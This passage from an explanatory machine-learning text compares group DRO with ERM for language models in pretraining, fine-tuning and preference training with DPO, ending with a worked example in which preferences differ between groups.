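The failure of group DRO depends on the training loss approaching zero, so whether it affects a language model depends on how the model is trained. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, and some loss remains, as in the experiments of Oren and colleagues. Group DRO and ERM can therefore still produce different models.

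Fine-tuning can be different because the data may consist of only a few thousand long examples, nearly all unique, and training may repeat them several times. A model with billions of parameters could then memorise the correct output for each example. The validation losses in the STaR-DRO experiments do not show whether this happens, because a model can have a substantial validation loss even when its training loss is near zero.

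Researchers have also applied distributionally robust methods to training language models on human preferences, which differ between regions and demographic groups and change over time. In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) address this variation by modifying direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of answers labelled with the one that people preferred. They report that their methods substantially improve alignment when preferences shift.

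Their results are not evidence about group DRO, because they do not use named groups. Their uncertainty sets instead contain the distributions near the training distribution, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence or the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another.

Whether group DRO would fail in preference training depends partly on who judges which answers. DPO uses a logistic loss on the difference between the model's scores for two answers. If each pair appears once, with one label, a large enough model can in principle bring the loss on every pair close to zero. ERM and group DRO then have the same best solution, as they do on Waterbirds.

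If different groups judge the same pair and disagree, the loss cannot fall to zero. Suppose 90% of the labels for a pair come from a group that prefers answer A, and 10% from a group that prefers answer B. The model's input does not identify the group, so the model must assign a single probability p to A being the preferred answer. ERM gives p = 0.9, with losses of 0.11 for the larger group and 2.30 for the smaller one. Group DRO gives p = 0.5, with a loss of 0.69 for both. The two methods differ here even without regularisation, and a larger model does not remove the difference.
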